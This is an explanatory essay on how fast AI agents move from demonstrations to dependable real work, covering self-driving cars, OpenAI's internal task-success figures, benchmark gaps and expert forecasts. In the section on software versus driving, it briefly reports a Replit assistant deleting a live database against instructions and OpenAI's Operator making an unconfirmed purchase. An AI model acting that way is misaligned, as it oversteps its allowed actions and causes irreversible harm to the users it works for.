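Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a long wait between prototype and product. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy dates the first demonstrations to the 1980s, including a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014 he rode in a car from the Google project that became Waymo, and it drove perfectly. But this was one drive, and he says that real-world driving then revealed many separate situations in which the cars behaved badly, each of which engineers had to fix.

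The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) describes a bet made that year between the writers Timothy B. Lee and Ryan Avent on how soon self-driving cars would be dependable. Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. Lee bet him $500 that on her 16th birthday, in 2026, a person without a driving licence would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. For Avent to win, the trip had to be both possible and legal. According to National Review, Lee expected self-driving cars to reach consumers eventually, but not before the 2030s.

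Others were more optimistic. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2016 that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but Tesla missed that date. *Self driving car bets* is a forecaster's account of betting at even odds in early 2016 that self-driving ride services would operate in ten US cities by July 2023, and then making a dozen similar bets. He lost, as the first service that might have counted did not start until 2022, in Phoenix.

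Waymo has grown quickly since then. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counts five major cities with its service in 2025, and Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that it reached 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September 2026. The forecaster's ten cities therefore took a little over ten years instead of seven and a half. An error of about three years is large for a bet with a deadline, but the forecast was still a fairly good estimate of how long the technology would take.

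Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger, a cost and logistics problem that a single demonstration ride can't reveal.

Lee appears to have won his bet. Waymo's services operate within metropolitan areas, whereas the trip from Washington to Philadelphia is about 140 miles, mostly by motorway. Brooks writes that Waymo backed off from motorway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents. But Avent was closer than the terms of the bet suggest, because in 13 areas a person without a licence can now ride across town in a driverless car. It was right to forecast that such cars would exist by 2026, but not that they would replace learning to drive.

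### How far software resembles driving

If AI agents follow the same path, the impressive systems of 2026 might not be dependable until the late 2030s. Whether they take that long depends mainly on how serious a mistake would be and how easily people can catch it. In a passage that Superagent quotes, Karpathy says the gap between demonstration and product is very large for "some kinds of tasks", especially where the consequences of failure are too serious.

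A self-driving car must decide correctly in a fraction of a second, and nobody can undo a crash. A coding agent, by contrast, usually produces a draft that people can test and discard. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this human check has let coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone.

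A good automatic check makes an even bigger difference. If a test accepts every correct result and rejects every wrong one, the 70% system from the start of this section can try again after each failure, and it will deliver a correct result within five attempts 99.8% of the time. The product is then as reliable as it looks in a demonstration that shows only the best of five attempts. This doesn't work for driving, because a car can't make five attempts at a junction and keep the best one.

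The advantage shrinks if the check is imperfect. Suppose the test accepts 10% of wrong results. Each attempt has a 70% chance of producing a correct result and a 3% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so about 4% of accepted results are wrong. More attempts don't reduce that share. Raising reliability above about 96% requires a better test or a better model, and writing a test for every way a program can fail is slow.

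Some agents also act directly on live systems, which makes their situation closer to a car's. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Karpathy considers serious software a safety-critical field too. He makes an exception for "vibe coding", in which people let AI write a program without checking the code closely. A weekend project can tolerate crashes that would be unacceptable in a payroll system.

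Regulation also delays driverless cars, because a company needs permission to carry passengers without a driver. Most software needs no licence, except in fields where it can kill people. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and no current agent benchmark could verify a rate anywhere near that low. An agent that drafts code for an airline's website could therefore be in daily use many years before regulators accept one that writes flight-control software without human review, even if both use the same model.

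## How far does performance on tests carry over to real work?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published how often their agents succeed at jobs company staff give them. Benefits from AI are more likely to appear at AI companies than elsewhere, because their employees know the tools well, use them heavily and rarely need a regulator's permission to use them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, sorts research tasks by how long they would take a person. Between March and October, the estimated share that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table adds figures from the same report, as cited in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты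 OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users | 25% |

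Some rows are broad categories and others are single activities, so the rows may overlap. The table also mixes long and short tasks. If checking on a training run takes less time than writing inference code, part of the 54-point difference between them comes from task length.

### How OpenAI estimated success

An earlier post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), describes the method. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure. Task lengths were also estimates, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) says OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

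Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly distort a success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, the classifier can't judge 50 of them, and 23 of the other 50 succeed. The published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 73%.

The classifier may also accept work that only looks finished, which would make the published rates too high. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers found that assignments that looked complete could contain mistakes that took substantial work to correct.

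On the other hand, an agent that finishes a job after one correction from a researcher doesn't count as succeeding without help, though it may have saved her most of a day. In the six months before the September post, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of these tasks without help, they completed at least 70% with or without help.

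This helps explain why researchers value agents that fail most long tasks when left alone. OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These choices were hypothetical, and developers in METR's 2025 trial rated their tools more highly than the measurements justified.

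OpenAI's main caveat is that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. This can raise the success rate even if the agents don't improve. Suppose a team delegates only two kinds of work, and agents succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the inference code tasks. The overall success rate is 36% if monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, and 52% if it makes up half.

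The rise from 23% to 46% could also understate the improvement, if researchers gave agents harder three-hour tasks in October than in March. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could settle the question by giving the March and October models the same sample of past tasks, which is how METR compares models.

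### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do on the job. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He compares these lengths with the ones implied by scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that task length doubles with every five points. The implied lengths are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

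Naam argues that researchers select tasks a program can score, which favours tidy problems over the messy ones that make up most jobs. He doesn't claim that the benchmarks mismeasure performance on the tasks they include. He also argues that the gap between test performance and real work is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing there too.

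A rough check on the growth rate is possible with the two task lengths that OpenAI reported for both March and October. Suppose a typical task takes 2 hours 50 minutes in the shorter group and 5 hours 40 minutes in the longer one. Fitting METR's kind of logistic curve to the success rates gives these horizons:

| Required success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
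| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's figure partly by coincidence, because he made adjustments that this calculation leaves out. In the table, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled almost as fast as METR's horizon does on tests, while the 80% horizon barely changed, so the same data can support opposite conclusions about the pace of progress.

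The 80% row is much less certain because agents were well below 80% success in both groups, so the curve has to be extended to much shorter tasks. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and the doubling time would be six months instead of 19. Naam had more data than these two groups, because OpenAI's charts cover several other task lengths, but an 80% horizon for this kind of work is still hard to estimate.

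Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This correction is fair, because a few bad requests can make an agent look far less capable than it is. If one request in ten is impossible as written, an agent must succeed at 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, and on the October curve the 89% horizon is only about a third as long as the 80% horizon. However, employees give unclear instructions too, so anyone estimating how an agent will do at work should perhaps leave unclear requests in the test.

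Part of the 33-fold gap arises because the two measures may be based on different people's working time. METR's testers are new to each project, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would take, a job that METR would count as nine hours might take them less than one. Dividing by ten would reduce the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold for OpenAI and from 41-fold to 4.1-fold for Google, or to about two doublings each. At one doubling every four months, benchmarks would then be seven or eight months ahead of real work instead of 20 or more.

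Naam replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. He is right that speed leaves part of them unexplained, and ten is the upper limit on how many times faster specialists work. If they are only three times as fast, gaps of 11-fold and 14-fold remain. But a difference in speed can't explain why a gap grows over time unless that difference grows too. A better explanation for the growth may be that researchers delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, which OpenAI's data can't rule out.

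The rule about human help could also widen the gap. METR lets an agent run until it finishes or reaches a limit. A researcher may step in after ten minutes because she is in a hurry or has changed her mind, so nobody finds out whether the agent would have succeeded alone.

Naam therefore makes a strong case that agents perform worse at real work than on tests, but a weaker one that they also improve more slowly at it. A nine-hour 80% horizon on a benchmark chart does not mean that an agent will correctly complete a day's work at a company four times out of five. The evidence on the rate of improvement covers only a few months, and OpenAI changed its method during that time.

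### Tasks that need judgment

Much ordinary work is harder to verify than a benchmark task, as Lee points out in his newsletter Understanding AI. METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the same difference between tasks inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code run faster. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent.

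For the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November, METR tested models' judgment directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Summaries differ on whether the best designs were useless or borderline useful, but either way METR could not rely on a model to design evaluations.

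Designing an evaluation is like much professional work. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring, foresee how a model might cheat and notice when a test has become too easy. No program can check whether she has done this well, which also makes the skill hard to train. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who studied agents' reliability, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He also said that the field needs much more work of this kind.

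Two such tasks are a small sample. METR's staff are experts at designing evaluations and may also reject most ideas from people, so a fair comparison would have them score human designs too, without knowing who wrote each design. The result is more convincing because OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints, telling the company that agents lacked research judgment and produced "AI slop", careless output that someone has to review closely.

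Instructions at work also leave a lot unsaid. In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that 42 of the 53 models in one test said to walk. A colleague would rarely need to be told to bring the car. Newer models may well get this question right, but most jobs have many similar requirements that nobody writes down.

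Researchers have hardly measured how well AI test results carry over to clinical work. The Stanford index cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, in which nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. A high score on exam-style questions shows that a model can answer when someone has already selected the relevant facts, but a doctor first has to get those facts from a patient who may leave out important ones.

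### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents whole jobs instead of test questions. It used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including work in game development, architecture, animation and data analysis. The freelancers had taken a median of about 11.5 hours per project and a mean of about 29. Agents received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compared their results with the freelancers' to judge whether a reasonable client would accept them.

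When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 did so on 1.7%. Many submissions were incomplete, poorly done or saved in files that would not open. All these agents predate the current frontier models, so the scores don't show what agents can do in late 2026.

The freelance results can be compared with METR's chart for the same period. GPT-5's 50% horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR's curve would give it roughly a one in five chance of completing an 11.5-hour software task. Its score on the freelance projects was less than a tenth of that. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of work, since many of the projects required video, sound or three-dimensional models, which METR's tasks don't test.

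The index is also easier than freelancing in one respect, because it leaves out projects that require talking to the client. A freelancer often spends the first hours of a job finding out what the client wants. An agent that could ask questions might do better than its score suggests, or it might fail at a part of the job the index doesn't cover.

### From more code to finished products

When each worker does more, the company doesn't always produce more. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

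A 180% increase means 2.8 times as much coding activity, and a 30% increase means 1.3 times as many releases. If both applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity. The extra work may have gone into larger and better releases, or into code that nobody needed. It may also have been held up waiting for people to review it. The downloads are some evidence against larger and better releases, since users would presumably want better software, but they may take a while to notice it.

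Checking can become the slow step even when the AI's output is impressive. On 6 October OpenAI published several hundred mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised another 14. Many of the proofs came in a formal version that a computer can check, but most business documents have no equivalent, so somebody has to read them.

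Effects on profit are even harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on earnings before interest and taxes was 37%, little changed from 39% in the 2025 survey.

That share didn't grow, which suggests that wider use of agents had not yet brought financial results to more companies. The size of the results could still have changed, since a company that gained 0.1% in 2025 and 5% in 2026 would count as a "yes" both times. The answers also depend on managers' beliefs, and few companies can separate the effect of AI on earnings from that of prices, hiring and demand.

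### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Many articles claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. The number comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

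The report found that 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into use successfully. The remaining 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded. The report encouraged the misreading that 95% of pilots failed by stating that only 5% of pilots were producing substantial value.

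General-purpose chatbots did much better, though headlines about the 95% figure rarely include this result. Half of the organisations had piloted one and 40% had put one into use, so four out of five pilots succeeded by the same measure.

The figures are also imprecise. The researchers based them on interviews instead of company accounts, and counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations, 5% is two or three of them, and one more success would have raised the figure to about 7%. The interviews took place in the first half of 2025, when few companies had agents that could work through long tasks. The report is reasonable evidence that companies then struggled to turn custom AI tools into measurable gains, but it can't support an exact failure rate and doesn't describe the agents of late 2026.

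### Slow institutions or limited agents

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation for why strong models have modest effects. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, deciding to use those products, and reorganising work around them, and they expect the last two steps to be slow.

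The main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big improvements came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the building and change how people worked. That took nearly 40 years, although the motors had worked from the start. If AI is similar, a company that gives its staff a chatbot and leaves everything else unchanged shouldn't expect much higher profits.

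Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that tests measure the right thing. A model that passes the bar exam has shown legal knowledge, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. Companies have other reasons to wait, such as liability for mistakes and rules on confidential data. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a Faster, Please! commentary on Claude Mythos Preview's record time horizon, argues that such a record alone won't persuade American companies to hand work over to AI.

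One reply is that agents may not need companies to reorganise. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory, an agent can read the manuals, connect incompatible databases and learn a company's procedures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company much as a new employee does. He thought adoption could then be abrupt, because companies that had never got round to using weaker tools would go straight to one that needs little preparation.

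The spread of coding agents partly supports this reply. Most professional developers adopted them within about two years, without waiting for their employers to redesign software development. But software is a favourable case, because drafts are easy to test and programmers already kept most of their work in a form computers can read. In a hospital or a building firm, more of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. Agents also can't shorten every kind of delay. They might prepare an application for a new drug in a day, but the trial still has to run long enough for side effects to appear.

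Institutional delay can't fully explain the gap between tests and work, because the gap also appears inside OpenAI. Its researchers want to use agents, and the median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at list prices. Yet those agents completed only a quarter of the inference coding without help, and regulation and legal caution don't explain that result. A law firm that removed every internal obstacle would still need agents that can handle unclear instructions, unfamiliar systems and work that no program can check.

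## What do experts and forecasters predict, and how accurate have they been?

Most of the dates that people quote for advanced AI come from asking researchers, economists or practised forecasters when they expect a milestone, then combining their answers. The milestones that attract the most attention, such as AI that can do any job, haven't been reached, so nobody can tell yet who was right. But many forecasts about test scores, professions and AI-written code have come due, and they show what kinds of mistakes forecasters make.

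### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, and its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. On a separate question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

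The two dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. Grace and colleagues consider it possible that some ignored this instruction.

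The more likely explanation is a framing effect, in which people answer differently about the same event depending on how the question is worded. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may well choose a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". The questions also differed in other ways, and Grace and colleagues don't know which difference matters most. For example, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

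A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. Their combined date of 2047 therefore falls between the two groups' separate dates of about 2040 and 2057.

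The other rounds show the same gap between tasks and occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers 352 researchers gave in 2016. The source for the latest round is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts collected that round's answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026.

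| Survey round | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Researchers' forecast of when AI could do every task hardly moved in the first six years, then came 18 years closer in the two rounds after the release of ChatGPT. Their forecasts for 32 specific tasks changed less. Between 2022 and 2023, these dates moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. The difference arises partly because a task expected within ten years can't come more than ten years closer. But it also suggests that the distant date reflects a general mood about AI more than a step-by-step estimate.

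The 2024 answers are two years old. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, and about 10% replied. After it removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Portfolio says the sample probably has too few researchers from frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite. These researchers are also the people who have used the unreleased models.

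Researchers' forecasts don't always move earlier. In a separate survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents collectively gave a 50% probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among those who had also answered in 2016, the combined date for that probability moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that the change may be due to chance.

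### Panels of experts and superforecasters

Surveys may give different dates because different people answered them. A panel avoids this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and a group from the general public answers the same questions. The vast majority of the early forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

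In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists to estimate the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert put it at 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

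The panel's headline date, 2050, applies only if that happens. The experts gave an 80% chance that it happens at all and, if it does, an even chance that it happens by 2050, which implies a 40% chance by 2050. Their other dates similarly imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065, so their overall 50% date lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that it happens, with 2047 as their date if it does.

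Definitions can't explain all the disagreement between LEAP and the AI Impacts survey. LEAP's milestone excludes physical work, which should make it easier to reach, yet its experts chose a later date than the AI Impacts researchers, who were asked about every task. LEAP's other requirements should make the milestone harder to reach, since a majority of the panel has to agree that AGI exists and the system has to be on sale. But Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even about the same definition.

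Panel members have changed their views slowly. In 2025 and 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) examined what capable AI would do to the US economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The paper's abstract reports that the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically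 expect 2.0% in the medium run. After ten years, the extra half a point would make the economy about 5% larger, a large gain but far smaller than the transformation that some AI companies describe.

Karger and colleagues split the variation in the experts' forecasts of these economic effects into a part due to the pace of AI and a part due to its effects. They found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Two economists who both expect AI to surpass people at most office work by 2030 can still give very different forecasts of growth if one thinks firms will reorganise quickly and the other thinks they will take decades. More accurate forecasts of AI's capabilities would therefore resolve only a small part of the disagreement.

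### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast the answer to a question and revise their forecast at any time. It combines these forecasts into a community forecast that changes from day to day, whereas survey results may be two years old when they are published.

Metaculus has two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive. For "weakly general AI", one system has to pass a set of tests that includes a Turing-style conversation, a school mathematics exam and the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question on the "first general AI system" adds harder requirements, including a robot that can assemble a model car. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

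Over about five years, these forecasts went from 50 years away to about five, according to Sarma and colleagues. But the date for the harder question slipped from about 2031 to about 2033 during 2025, then moved earlier, to October 2032. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, has also revised its dates.

A good forecast should change when news arrives, but not in a predictable direction. If a forecaster knows that she will name an earlier date next year, she already has a reason to name it now. Without news, the median should drift slightly later, because each year without AGI rules out one of the early dates. By this standard, the reversals on Metaculus are reassuring, while the long decline from 50 years to five suggests that the older forecasts were much too late or that forecasters overreacted to ChatGPT and its successors.

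Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power. That would be true if the methods were independent, but a Metaculus user, a LEAP panelist and a surveyed researcher may all have looked at the same METR chart in the same week, and they could all be wrong for the same reason.

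Metaculus's question about the "first general AI system" resolves only when one system has met every requirement, so the date depends on whichever requirement is met last. Difficulty assembling a model car would delay that date even if AI had already taken over most office work.

### How to score a probability

A forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong, but it can be scored. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question,

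Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and a group of experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it that month. The superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. The worst possible score is 1, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If AI had not reached gold-medal level by then, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

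The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance and reports 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. Her expected score worsens to 0.20 if she reports 0%, and to 0.25 if she reports 50%. Tournaments need a scoring system with this property because forecasters could otherwise win by exaggerating.

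One bad score isn't enough to judge a forecaster, and AGI forecasters don't yet have a longer record. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political questions that were resolved within months. That record makes their judgment worth hearing, but it is weak evidence that they can forecast a technology in 2047.

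### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, arranged a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four AI benchmarks. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* compares their forecasts for June 2022 with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
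| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected scores of about 50% on MATH until 2025. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high when the best model scored about 7%. Luck also contributed to the size of the error, because Google published the winning result, from a model called Minerva, within days of the deadline. If the contest had closed two weeks earlier, the MATH forecast would have looked far more accurate, but forecasters with a good sense of the pace of progress would still have given a jump like Minerva's a higher probability.

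The mathematical olympiad forecast was part of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. When the first questions came due, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) described the olympiad result as "even more surprising" than those on the other tests participants had forecast, which were MATH, MMLU and a reading-comprehension test. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of just under 10%, and experts about 25%.

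The experts did better than the superforecasters on these four questions, but the results aren't independent. Language models improved faster than most people expected in 2022, and that one surprise would make all four forecasts wrong in the same direction. Experts who follow AI may also tend to predict fast progress, which helps their scores when progress is fast and would hurt them in a slowdown.

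Newer forecasts show the same tendency. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. That model had passed the public's forecast and almost reached the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

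The experts' forecast that task length would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. That matches METR's original long-run figure, so the experts may not have accounted for the faster pace since 2024. Their longer-term forecast was slower still. They gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, which requires only 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, or one about every 20 months. A seven-month doubling time would have put the date in 2027. Some may have expected progress to slow, and others may have doubted that METR could still measure tasks of that length. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 was closer to their short-term forecast.

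The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an earlier wave of LEAP, that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 probably also overestimated how long AI would need to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. They expected it to take 22 years. Referees still have to judge whether any of the manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026 meets that standard, but 2045 now looks very late.

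### Forecasts that were too fast

The most famous mistaken predictions about AI were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do within 20 years. By 1985 they could do very little of it. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for a computer to beat the world champion, about four times as long as they had predicted.

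Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He believed he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

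Hinton's remark combined a forecast about what AI could do with advice about radiology, and the advice didn't follow from the forecast. Besides reading images, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order and take responsibility for the diagnosis. If AI makes scans cheaper to read, doctors may order more of them, which could raise the demand for radiologists. A hospital that had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would now be short of radiologists, even with good software.

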